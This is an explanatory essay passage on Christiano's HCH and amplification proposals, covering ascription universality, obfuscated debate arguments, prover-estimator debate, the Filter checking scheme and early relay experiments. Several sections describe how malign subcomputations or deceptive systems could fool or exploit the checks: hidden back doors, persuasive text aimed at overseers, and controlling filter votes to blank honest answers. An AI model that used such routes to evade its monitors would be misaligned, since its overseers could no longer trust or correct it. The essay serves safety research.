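Hugh could respond to all this by refusing any question whose purpose isn't clear to him. Suppose he wrongly refuses one harmless question in a hundred. If an answer needs work from all 111 Hughs in a tree with two levels below the root, and the refusals are independent, the tree produces the answer about a third of the time. With one more level there are 1,111 Hughs, and it succeeds about once in 70,000 tries. In practice the odds can be better, because a Hugh whose question is refused can reword it or find another route. But the refusals may be correlated, since a copy who gets the same question will probably refuse it for the same reason.

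A less cautious tree would get more done, and somebody else might build it. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* made this point about translation, arguing that if Christiano wants his method to compete with other kinds of AI, it should also compete with versions of itself that don't break tasks into such small pieces. A version whose Hughs read whole sentences would translate better, and one whose Hughs ran programs they couldn't explain might produce better turbine forecasts.

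Christiano wrote early on, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could avoid this tradeoff.

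## Could the tree understand every program it runs?

The Hughs wouldn't have to refuse programs they can't explain if they could learn to explain them. Christiano proposed this in 2018 in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He wrote that an optimization daemon "has to actually think thoughts", including thoughts about how to subvert the system. If the Hughs can divide up the work of understanding those thoughts, they can inspect a program before relying on it and reject it if it is doing anything bad.

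A benign program that forecasts cracks in the turbine might keep a running total of wear, while a malign one also has to predict who will read the forecast and what they will do about it. One Hugh might notice that the forecast depends on a number unrelated to wear, and another that this number rises with the cost of a shutdown. Neither has to understand the whole program. A third Hugh who gets both reports can ask why the cost of a shutdown should affect a forecast of cracks.

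### Would the checking ever end?

Interpreting a program may itself require searches, for instance to find out what a block of numbers represents, and these searches might also find daemons. Christiano answers this by induction. The Hughs need only the kinds of searches that the daemon itself does to make sense of the world, and he expects those to be easier than the search that found the daemon. Checking their results requires still easier searches, so the process isn't circular.

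Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose the tree tries every 128-bit program for a trillion steps each, which takes about 3.4 × 10^50 steps. A search inside any one program can then try at most a trillion candidates. If that search tries a million smaller programs, each gets at most a million steps, which leaves few steps for a third search inside those.

But this limits only what a program can do, and understanding a program may take far more work than running it, as with cryptographically scrambled code. Christiano thinks that humans can't break up the internal structure of some hypotheses. The induction also assumes that a harmful program itself did the reasoning behind the harm. An exhaustive search could find a text that persuades Hugh of something false without any reasoning about Hugh, so there would be no such reasoning to detect.

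### What the tree would have to know

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define the property the tree needs, which he called ascription universality. Roughly, the tree must be better informed than any computation below a certain size. He regards the definition as preliminary, and parts of it are informal.

People find out what the tree believes by asking it. If it answers that there are "probably" infinitely many twin primes, that counts as its belief. A chess program can't answer such questions, and a malign program might lie, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from what a program does. An observer might assume that a chess program is trying to win, and work out what it must believe about the value of a pawn for its moves to make sense. The observer might also look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for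 the number 113,327, and would have output 0 had that number not been prime, then in some sense the program knows that the number is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this precise, because doing so requires imagining that a mathematical fact were different.

The inference from a program's outputs to its beliefs mustn't itself supply the knowledge. A program that prints "yes" to every question doesn't know Fermat's Last Theorem, even though it answers "yes" when asked whether the theorem is true. One commenter objected that outputs can't determine what an agent believes, so the observer ends up prescribing its beliefs. But Christiano doesn't need a single correct interpretation, because he requires the tree to be better informed than the program under every reasonable one. The vaguest part of his definition is still what counts as reasonable.

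The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. It would be too strict to require the tree to be more accurate on every question. An engineer who correctly learns that a turbine has new bearings may lower her estimate of a crack from 3% to 1%, and then the turbine cracks. She was better informed and further from the truth. Christiano therefore brings in a referee who has beliefs of his own. Let R, T and P be the expectations of the referee, the tree and the program. The tree dominates the program, in the referee's eyes, if

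R[X | Φ(T, P)] = R[T[X] | Φ(T, P)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. In words: tell the referee any simple fact about what the tree and the program believe, and his best guess for X is whatever he then expects the tree's estimate to be. ("Nice" means roughly that someone could confirm Φ by looking at finitely many of their beliefs.) Suppose he hears that the tree puts the chance of a crack at 2% and the program puts it at 60%. If the tree dominates, he says 2%. If he wants to go even slightly higher, he thinks the program may know something that the tree has missed.

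No fixed tree can dominate every program, since a more sophisticated program always exists. The tree's budget therefore depends on the program, and the tree is universal if it dominates every program given the corresponding budget. In the comments, Christiano says he is aiming for a tree with budget kn to dominate a computation with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1. He is referring to versions of HCH that get some help from perfect optimization, such as one that first receives the most useful hint of a given length.

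The constant k matters most when the tree must also check its own checks. If k is 10, checking a tree of 11 billion nodes takes about 110 billion nodes, or a tree one level deeper. If each check is itself checked, the fifth check takes about 10^15 nodes. If each check instead needed the square of the number of nodes in what it checked, the fifth would take more than 10^320.

To meet this standard, a tree has to know everything that the program's success gives people reason to believe. Being cautious isn't enough, because if the tree answers "I don't know" about the turbine while the program forecasts correctly, the referee will trust the program.

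### Three programs to understand

Christiano tests the idea on searches like the one for the turbine, where f is the program that the search finds.

Suppose first that f makes short deductions from a list of axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The Hughs can follow the deductions and compute how probable the record would be if the axioms were true. Say they start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the axiom about Bob, and that he twitches in 60% of his bluffs if it is true and 20% if it is false. In the record, he twitched in ten of twelve bluffs, which is 3^10 × 0.5^2, or about 14,800, times as likely if the axiom is true. The odds are now about 15 to 1 in favour, and the Hughs can use the axiom to reach the same conclusions as f. If f relied on an axiom about the people reading its forecasts, the Hughs would find it while following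 the deductions. This is the easiest case, as long as the Hughs can see the record and have words for whatever the axioms are about.

A physical model is harder to understand. Here f sets up a situation, simulates what happens next and reads off the answer. The Hughs can again compute how well the model explains the record, but the model may contain much more than the answer. If f simulates every atom in a room with Alice and Bob in it, an observer might reasonably say that f knows what Alice is doing, although f contains only the positions of atoms. To know this too, the Hughs need what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people. They can test a rule against things they already know, such as which of the two was talking at noon.

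Christiano hopes that finding the bridge isn't much harder than finding f, because f must already encode part of the connection to answer questions about people. His induction depends on this. If f is 128 bits long and the shortest bridge is 200 bits, an exhaustive search for the bridge has 2^72 (about 5 × 10^21) times as many candidates as the search for f.

He invented his last example to be alien. The function f answers one fixed question, such as whether the stock market will rise today. It finds the matrix (a square table of numbers) with the largest determinant that satisfies certain constraints, then reports the top left entry. Each row and its matching column stand for the same yes-or-no statement. The entry where two statements meet acts as the probability that both are true, and the constraints are rules that such probabilities must obey.

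In a small version, the statements are "the market will rise" and "the central bank cut rates this morning", and f knows that the second is true. If p is the probability of a rise, the matrix is

p  p
p  1

and its determinant, p − p², is largest at p = 1/2. So f forecasts 50%. Now add the statement "the takeover will go ahead", and suppose that a takeover together with a rate cut guarantees a rise. If s is the probability of the takeover, the new determinant is s(1 − p)(p − s), which is largest at p = 2/3 and s = 1/3. The forecast goes up to 67%, and f has also put the chance of a takeover at 33%, although nobody asked.

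This makes sense to anyone who knows what the rows stand for, but the Hughs see only nine numbers. They soon learn from the record that the top left number is a good forecast. To be as well informed as f, they must also discover that the 1/3 is about a takeover, and decide whether to believe it.

Christiano hopes that ordinary Bayesian reasoning would lead them there. They could suppose that f follows certain constraints and, separately, that it happens to forecast well. Or they could suppose that the world tends to match the matrix with the largest determinant, under some reading of the rows, which would explain both facts. The second explanation gets more weight if it is shorter. He calls this discussion speculative. There is a mathematical argument for the method, but he doesn't want the tree to depend on having it, because such an argument may be much harder to find than f, and some good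 methods may not have one. Programs that "just work" worry him more than programs that design other programs, because a tree that understands the designer also understands why the designer trusted the design.

### Removing malign programs or outweighing them

Christiano sees two ways a universal tree could be used against malign programs. The first is to filter them out. A malign program knows, in the sense above, what it is trying to achieve, so the tree knows too and can delete it. Once the malign turbine program is deleted, the honest one produces the forecast, even if the malign one was ten bits shorter. But a single missed program could still determine the forecast.

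Alternatively, the tree could replace the universal prior with its own. The Hughs would then judge which kinds of programs are plausible, without having to identify any particular program as malign. A universal tree makes these judgments better than the malign programs do, so the tree's predictions prevail over theirs.

The new prior may have to be much better, though. If a shutdown costs $1 million and a crack costs $10 billion, the company shuts the turbine down whenever it puts the chance of a crack above one in 10,000. The malign program will have no effect only if the prior starts it at least 14 bits behind the honest one. If it is ten bits shorter than the honest program, the Hughs' judgment has to shift the balance by 24 bits, a factor of about 17 million.

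### Better informed in whose eyes?

A tree can dominate a program from Hugh's point of view but not from a chemist's. The definition even requires the tree to know everything the referee knows, because otherwise the referee would sometimes trust himself over the tree. In Christiano's example, a debate that he judges himself may be universal from his point of view, but a debate that Alice judges can't be unless he believes she knows everything he does. Likewise, the engineers who build an AI could at most conclude that they themselves expect it to serve its users well.

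Christiano thinks a subjective guarantee is enough. People worry about malign programs because they have an argument that something bad will happen, and they lose that reason to worry if they come to expect the tree to cope. For example, if a program proposes a computer design with a hidden back door that would work, a universal tree knows about the back door. He accepts that a program will sometimes trick the tree by luck, because it made an assumption that looked silly but turned out to be right.

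This is less reassuring when the referee doesn't understand the subject. If he knows no chemistry, he may have every reason to trust the tree, and it may still approve a plant that any chemist would have stopped. In reply to a similar worry, Christiano said that people should be "pretty happy" to learn that an AI looks safe to someone who knows little chemistry. He also said that a proper definition shouldn't lead to such roundabout conclusions, and that he expected to change this one before anybody had to rely on it.

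### A table with no beliefs

A dangerous system could also pass the test because it has no hidden beliefs to find. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a system that is deceiving its programmers and has hidden beliefs that a universal tree would discover. The paper then replaces the system with a table of everything it would have said. The table gives the same deceptive answers but only looks them up, so an observer who studies its internal workings finds no deception.

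Training could fill a network with ready-made responses that are harmful because of how the training process chose them, even though nobody expects AI systems to be giant lookup tables. Hubinger thinks this could happen when a powerful amplified system distils another system into a network.

The remedy is to include the beliefs of whatever helped produce the system. This also covers the persuasive text that an exhaustive search finds. The text contains no knowledge of Hugh, but the search would have returned a different text if his weaknesses had been different. The search as a whole can therefore be credited with knowing what persuades him, by the same reasoning that credits a program with knowing that 113,327 is prime. Christiano likewise suggests applying universality to the entire process, including the selection.

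In the example above, the budget must then cover 3.4 × 10^50 steps instead of a trillion. A tree that could run the search could probably do k times as much computation, if k is small. Real networks may be more difficult. Hubinger warns that even if researchers could see everything inside a finished network, they might not see as clearly into the training that produced it.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

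Understanding a program piece by piece works only if somebody can judge each piece. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported trouble with this in experiments on debate, where two experts argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The experts break their answers into smaller claims and follow one disputed claim at a time until it is simple enough for the judge. Like HCH, debate relies on a tree of sub-questions, but it explores only one path through the tree.

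The dishonest debaters learned to make "obfuscated arguments", which have so many steps, so few of them wrong, that neither side can find the flaw even when both know the conclusion is false. A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but the dishonest debater claims it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number.

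Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then defends each of them the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds, one of the 1,048,576 claims is false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, arguments like this were possible for every physics question in their study, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string.

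Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps is only 74% sure that they are all correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only when the argument is small, or so robust that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

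A reply in the comments explains how this affects iterated amplification. A tree may divide a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and people can't always tell its wrong answer from a right one without unpacking the whole tree. An ideal HCH tree does unpack everything, so its 11 billion Hughs could check a million claims one by one and find the false one. Training unpacks only a few nodes, so obfuscated arguments threaten anything people could build more than they threaten the ideal tree.

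The ideal tree could still fail if the argument grows much faster than the program. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation may be short in a form that an AI can judge, but far too long for an AI to write out in a form that a human can judge. If the argument's length grows as the cube of the program's, for example, a thousand steps become a billion, and no constant k is enough for every program.

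### Debates in which hiding a flaw doesn't pay

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents rules that partly solve the problem. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks he is wrong, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim again. At the last step, human judgment decides the outcome.

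Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten and doesn't know which one it is. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick, he is off by one percentage point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can keep her average reward down, using computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win, but only if she knows the answer to every smaller claim and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if there is a fairly small number ρ such that, when each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong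 to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof that fails if any of its q steps fails has ρ = q. The rules will reject a correct argument if Alice can't find a stable version of it.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it can fail on individual ones. Bob's computation also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at a time, so ten claims multiply it by about a billion.

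In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proved that, under their rules, honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. Alice says which of her smaller claims are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors, and she loses if it is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a claim at random, with probabilities based on the argument's structure. If she is lying about the drug, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable are not, so he has at least a 25% chance of picking one of them. Over d levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ^d. With five levels and 99 smaller claims under each claim, the full argument has 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but for ρ = 4 Bob would almost certainly catch her within about 5,000 debates.

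They also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can only consult. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to show with few human judgments that a program is harmless. The natural argument is a list in which every item matters, because one malign part makes the conclusion false. If each claim depends on ten others and there are ten levels, ρ is 10 and ρ^d is 10 billion, the number of claims at the bottom. If those claims are all different, a checker needs at least 9.8 billion human judgments to be right 99% of the time. An HCH tree of 11 billion Hughs could supply them, so the theorem doesn't rule out Christiano's hoped-for budget of kn, but it does rule out checking such an argument with the few judgments that people can give while training a network.

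Malign reasoning would be easier to find if it had to take up a sizable part of a program. A random sample of 100 gates from the circuit that used 200 of its 5,200 gates to compute whether honesty would serve its aims would include at least one of those 200 about 98% of the time. But one AND gate looks like any other, so the Hugh who examined a sampled gate would still have to work out what it was for.

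### Checking without a truthful debater

Debate also assumes that one of the debaters is truthful and as capable as the other. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives methods by which a weak checker can verify a computation with help from a single prover it doesn't trust. One method requires a robust computation, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments in it are wrong. This again excludes the case in which one malign part decides everything. Another requires the judgments, or whatever else the computation consults, to follow a simple algebraic formula. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for all computations that consult a black box.

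*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work needed in the robust case by returning the prover to a saved state between questions, so that it can't fit its answers to what the checker has already asked. In the paper's experiment, an image classifier stood in for the human judge. The checker typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, even for a computation that called it 67 million times. The method fails if the prover can keep notes that survive the reset. A Hugh in a plain HCH tree has nowhere to keep such notes, but in strong HCH he could use the shared memory.

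## Could the tree check its own reasoning for malign parts?

The Hughs can inspect a program before they rely on it, but they have no obvious point at which to inspect a malign process that grows out of their own questions and answers. In 2019 Christiano proposed that the tree keep a transcript of each piece of work, with all its questions, sub-questions and answers, and that other Hughs examine it before anyone uses the result. He was thinking partly of the selection among ideas in a tree of 10^100 people. The examiners are also Hughs and can go wrong in the same ways, so somebody has to examine their work too.

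### Two procedures that call each other

Christiano's scheme has two parts. Filtered-HCH answers questions. Given a question and an allowance N, it works like this:

1. Hugh answers the question as he would in HCH, except that his sub-questions go to filtered-HCH.
2. The transcript goes to the other procedure, Filter, with an allowance of N − 1.
3. If Filter finds the transcript problematic, filtered-HCH returns a blank. Otherwise it returns Hugh's answer unchanged.

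Filter judges transcripts, and it puts all its questions to filtered-HCH:

1. It asks which of two arguments is more useful for deciding whether the transcript contains a problematic subcomputation, and goes on comparing until it has the best argument.
2. It asks three times whether, in light of that argument, the transcript contains a problematic subcomputation.
3. It goes with the majority.

Filter counts a blank comparison of arguments as a tie and a blank vote as a vote against the transcript.

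Suppose someone asks whether a cipher is secure. The root Hugh asks one copy whether any attack on the cipher works and another whether its keys are random. Somewhere in the attack branch, the Hughs have run a program that chooses its output to get a breakable cipher into use, and the branch reports that no attack works. Filter takes the transcript of that branch and compares arguments about it, such as "the branch tried too few attacks" and "one step depends on who will read the answer". The argument about the reader wins. Three Hughs, each with a filtered tree of helpers, consider it. Two find the transcript problematic and one doesn't.

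The root Hugh therefore gets a blank in reply to his question about attacks, along with a report that the keys are random. He can reword the question or admit that he doesn't know. Filter then examines the root Hugh's own transcript. The tree can delete the blanked branch from the transcript, so a branch that contributed nothing to the answer doesn't count against the transcript.

The allowance drops by one with each round of checking, so the process ends, and nobody checks the answers at the bottom. Counting only the votes, a question with an allowance of ten leads to 3^10 = 59,049 unchecked runs. In training, a network would supply most of the unchecked answers.

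There are two reasons to expect the examiners to notice something that the original Hughs missed. The first is that the examiners treat the whole transcript as suspect, while the original Hughs trust the replies they get. The second and main reason is universality, the property of knowing whatever a smaller computation can reasonably be said to know. If a malign process in the tree is trying to mislead people, it can reasonably be said to know why its attempt might work. A universal tree would know that too, and could withhold the answer.

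### Failures that strike at random

How well this works depends on what makes the tree go wrong. In October 2016 Christiano distinguished failures that could happen on any question from failures that only certain inputs cause.

Random failures add up. If ten assistants each have a 1% chance of turning malign, and one malign assistant is enough to spoil their joint answer, the group fails almost 10% of the time. In a tree of 1,111,111 Hughs who each have a one-in-a-million chance, at least one turns malign about 67% of the time. Christiano called the task of making a system fail less often than its parts "reliability amplification".

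Engineers catch errors in ordinary computers by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. In Christiano's 2016 version, three agents discuss a decision, propose one action each and vote for every proposal they approve of. The group then picks at random among the most popular proposals. The group is in trouble if two agents are malign, but that is rare. It is more likely that exactly one is malign, which happens about three times as often as a single agent fails. A random choice among the three proposals would then pick the malign one a third of the time, so the group would be no safer than a single agent. To improve on that, the two good agents have to be better than chance at recognising each other's proposals.

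That can be hard when a question has many good answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with agents who each pick an answer at random. If agents with different good answers can't agree at all, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. He also assumes that the agents have similar abilities, since a malign superintelligence could outargue two well-meaning humans. All Hughs are equally clever, but one who passes on the output of a malign program might be much harder to argue with.

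Filter avoids the problem of many good answers because its voters only decide whether a transcript is problematic. Suppose that a tree with a budget of n turns malign with probability ε = 10^-6, whatever the question, and that a check needs k = 10 times the budget. The check then has about ten times as many chances to go wrong, so it fails with probability kε = 10^-5. If the three checks fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is

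3(kε)²(1 − kε) + (kε)³ ≈ 3(kε)² = 3 × 10^-10.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal in his newsletter, puts the chance of a malign computation getting through at k²ε², or 10^-10. He omits a factor of 3, which hardly matters, but his figure is the chance that the vote goes wrong, whether or not the transcript contained anything malign. For a malign answer to get through, the original computation must also have turned malign. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 10^-6 × 3 × 10^-10 = 3 × 10^-16. If instead every malign transcript corrupts the Hughs who examine it, the filter does not reduce the chance below the original 10^-6.

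The amount of work checking takes also matters. Shah notes that the method needs k²ε to be much smaller than 1. With k = 10, k²ε is 0.0001, which easily meets this condition. With k = 1,000, each check fails once in a thousand times and the vote fails about three times in a million, which is more often than the tree being checked fails.

This arithmetic leaves out the choice of argument, which Filter makes only once. A malign process that controlled the deciding comparison could select a weak argument, and three honest voters would then find nothing wrong. If that comparison fails as often as a vote, with probability 10^-5, a malign answer gets through with probability 10^-11, which is still 100,000 times less likely than with no filter. Filter could also choose the argument separately for each voter, so that one bad choice would spoil only one vote.

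A commenter on Christiano's 2016 post couldn't see where random failures would come from. The commenter argued that if an agent turns malign, something in the question must have caused it, and in that case combining several agents might make failure more likely.

### Failures that happen every time

Suppose a question contains text that corrupts Hugh nine times out of ten. If three Hughs read it and vote, the majority will be wrong 97% of the time, so voting is less reliable than asking one Hugh.

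*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) includes a theorem about when voting among AI models works. If the right answer is more likely than each wrong one, enough independent votes can make failure arbitrarily rare. By the bound in the proof, if each voter is right 60% of the time, about 690 votes bring the failure rate on a yes-or-no question below one in a million. If each voter is right 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Copies of Hugh are especially likely to favor a wrong answer in this way, because they share the same weaknesses.

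Christiano's other 2016 problem, "security amplification", is to make such inputs harder to find. He measured security by this difficulty because an attacker won't choose questions at random. His method was meta-execution, in which each Hugh sees only a small piece of the input and uses pointers to refer to the rest.

In one of his examples, an agent fails badly whenever it reads or thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one Hugh looks at "not", another at "playing" and another at "solitaire". The Hugh who interprets the sentence handles something like "the claim that [x] is not doing [y]" without opening the pointers, so nobody reads the whole phrase. An attacker must then create a situation in which some Hugh comes up with the phrase himself. The Hughs can make this difficult by varying their wording at random. If Hugh chooses each of the three words from ten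 alternatives, he writes the dangerous phrase only once in a thousand times.

The filter can then work because an attack that always succeeded now succeeds only occasionally. If each of three voters independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of encountering the phrase, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million.

It is less clear that this works for a persuasive argument. The Hughs could avoid reading the whole argument by asking whether a conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b]. But an attacker might find an argument that convinces Hugh even when it is described in these abstract terms, and again when he reads a description of how he judged that description, and so on. Splitting up the work would never remove such an argument. Christiano had trouble imagining a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that passed every one of these tests would deserve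 to be called unreasonable. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tests all use Hugh's judgment, so a mistake he makes at every level would pass them too.

Christiano later added a note that meta-execution can't work by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible. The idea has received little attention since. A commenter who searched the forum for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found only one passing mention in three years, and asked why. Another commenter replied that such approaches sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

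### A checker with no room for the attacker

Filter might also cope with a dangerous input if the filtered tree that checks it can detect the attack but is too small to run it. This may be possible because, as Shah understands it, a malign computation that runs on top of well-meaning humans can make up only a small part of the tree's work.

Because running a program by hand is very wasteful, this is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which the checker needed ten times the tree's budget. Suppose an attacker's program takes a billion steps and the Hughs need 100 nodes to carry out each step, so the attack uses 100 billion nodes. If a tree ten times the size of a computation can understand it fully, ten billion nodes are enough to understand the program, a tenth of the number needed to run it. A question that makes the large tree run the program can't make the checker run it too, because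 the checker would run out of nodes first.

The hope therefore depends on the program being easier to understand than to run by hand. If understanding it took a tree 1,000 times its size, the checker would need a trillion nodes, enough to run the whole attack ten times. A scrambled program might easily be this hard to understand. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) establishes theoretical limits on filters that run in less time than the system they check, so a small checker can't be a general solution.

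Some attacks also fit in a single sentence, such as the advice to test several versions of every important finding on a few copies of Hugh and send up the most convincing one. The Hughs in a small tree can follow this advice as easily as those in a large one, if they are willing to.

Shah wrote that he didn't understand this proposal well enough to have an opinion. He wanted a more concrete example of how malign optimization could run on top of HCH even when the humans see only a small set of inputs on which they are secure. The request is reasonable because a filter is hard to judge without an example of what it should catch. The closest answer is probably Langlois's comparison with return-oriented programming in *Prize for probable problems*, but Langlois didn't give a series of questions that would make the Hughs run an attacker's program.

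One could build part of an example from Hubinger's method for running a Turing machine. None of its short questions could corrupt a Hugh, but together the Hughs could be running any program. The example still doesn't explain why careful Hughs would start running the machine, and a plain tree wouldn't have the resources for a long run. A shared memory would solve the resource problem, but it would also let the attacker put text where every Hugh could read it.

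### Filtering without "beliefs"

If the examiners must know whatever the malign process knows, it matters what counts as knowing. Christiano defined this requirement by comparing the tree's beliefs with those of other computations. *Universality and the "Filter"* (2021), a restatement written under Hubinger's guidance, objects that he used "belief" for several different things. It instead uses "action-shaping intelligible information", meaning facts that people can state in sentences and that affect what a system does. On this account, the fact that a rook is worth more than a bishop counts as a chess program's information if it helps explain the program's moves, so nobody has to decide whether the program believes it.

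The restatement illustrates the filter with a story about an HCH team that designs social programmes. After ten successful years, the team proposes turning everyone's skin blue, because this scores higher than any earlier plan on the measures it has developed. A human council finds the proposal odd but approves it, because it trusts the team's record and can think of a respectable motive. A third of the world's people turn blue before anyone stops the programme, and some become seriously ill. In another version, a filter checks health data and what people have written about changes to their bodies, and it raises the alarm when the team has treated four people.

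The story suggests that the filter could be useful for more than catching malign programs. The team's measures leave out things that people care about, even though the team isn't hiding anything and nobody has attacked it. A filter that only checked the transcript for a hostile process might find nothing, so the one in the story also takes into account information unrelated to the team's aims.

A commenter asked why this would be better than telling the human overseers to be conservative about anything that might go wrong, and whether it would take a lot of resources. The reply was that it might, but that a separate and better-informed check would describe the risks better than the overseers could. This is plausible in the story, since the council lacked information that the filter had. The story is weaker evidence about real trees, because *Universality and the “Filter”* doesn't define "useful"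 or "problematic", and the filter's verdict depends on what the Hughs take those words to mean. Even according to the restatement, the filter barely exists yet.

### When the filter withholds a good answer

A filter can also reject harmless transcripts. Suppose each voter wrongly condemns a harmless transcript 1% of the time. If the votes are independent, the majority does so about three times in 10,000. A tree of 1,111 Hughs, each with a transcript to check, then has a 72% chance of finishing without a false alarm, while a tree of 11,111 Hughs has less than a 4% chance. Some harmless transcripts, such as an honest study of how swindlers persuade people, will also look suspicious to every Hugh who examines them, and the tree may never be able to return those.

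Shah describes Filter as a search for the best argument that a transcript is problematic. This could make false alarms more common, because among billions of arguments, some will make a harmless transcript sound sinister. *Universality and the “Filter”* gives a more balanced definition, in which the search is for the argument most useful for deciding, and that could be an argument that the transcript is harmless. Under either definition, the search selects whichever argument most impresses the Hughs who compare them, so it might select one that manipulates the Hughs.

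A user who responds to a blank by asking again, perhaps with different random wording, until an answer gets through can undo much of Filter's benefit. Suppose a dangerous question turns the tree malign 99.9% of the time, and Filter catches 99% of malign transcripts and never withholds a good one. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 999 malign answers and 100 good ones get through, so the user will get a malign answer about 91% of the time. He would be safer if he treated a long run of blanks as a warning about the question and stopped.

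### Attacks aimed at the filter

An attacker who knows about Filter can write for the examiners as well as for the root Hugh. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns generally that schemes in which helper systems train or verify a main AI system will fail if the main system exploits the helpers. It rates several schemes by judgment, not measurement. It rates iterated amplification that works by imitation "high" for the main system's ability to exploit its helper, "low" for its incentive to do so, and "medium" for overall risk. It rates debate "medium" for ability and "high" for both incentive and overall risk.

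The low incentive makes sense for a network that learns only to copy what filtered-HCH returns, including blanks, because it is not rewarded for getting past the filter. But people find blanks annoying, and if the trainers began to reward the network for returning fewer of them, it would have an incentive to learn what the examiners fail to notice. A malign subcomputation inside the tree has that incentive from the start, because its answer has no effect unless it passes the filter.

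An attacker may not even need to get its own answer through. If it controls Filter's votes, it can't write anything to the root Hugh, but it can decide which of other people's answers he sees. If ten branches report on the cipher and nine of them have found a weakness, the attacker can blank those nine and let through the one that overlooked it. Every word that reaches the root then comes from an honest Hugh. The root Hugh could ask why nine branches came back blank, but he would have to ask other filtered trees.

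## What have experiments with divided work and teams of AI agents shown?

Nobody has built an HCH tree close to the size this argument concerns, so no experiment has tested whether one would develop a malign optimizer. Researchers have tested only some of the argument's premises, mainly whether hard thinking can be done in small separate pieces and whether a group behaves in ways its members don't when working alone.

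In 2018, in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano forecast good demonstrations of finely divided reasoning within one or two years. Trained models might do much of the work once they were good enough, or people could leave parts of the reasoning as stubs. Ordinary people would then stand in for the missing branches, and a sceptic could challenge any stub and have it worked out in full. He didn't mean that a crowd would invent something like Hessian-free optimization entirely by hand.

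Two years later the demonstrations hadn't appeared. He thought the physics questions that had seen slow progress were easier than Hessian-free optimization but subject to basically the same problems. He invited the person who had asked about the forecast to check again after another year, and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence. He also said the delay had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. If he was right about the cause, the missed deadline is only weak evidence that hard thinking can't be divided.

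### Ten minutes each

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve puzzles in relay between September and November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both some mathematics and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen them before. The players started 40 problems and solved four, working for 48 hours in total.

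The score looks worse than it is. The 48 hours average out to 72 minutes per problem, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many of the problems may have run out of players, since 15 of the 40 never had more than five.

In the longest chain, forty-one people worked on one problem for nearly seven hours, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was difficult in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step. Sometimes reading the material took the whole turn. The commenter who compared short-lived scientists to alchemists would expect this result.

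The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Anyone could do that without knowing what the test was for. Such jobs were easy once somebody had identified them, but players had to understand the problem to do so, and few had time.

A relay is also a poor model of an HCH tree. Each player inherited everything that earlier players had written, while a Hugh gets one question and can send parts of it to others. Goldhaber, who led the project, didn't think it settled much, because he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame for the results.

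### Judging an argument one step at a time

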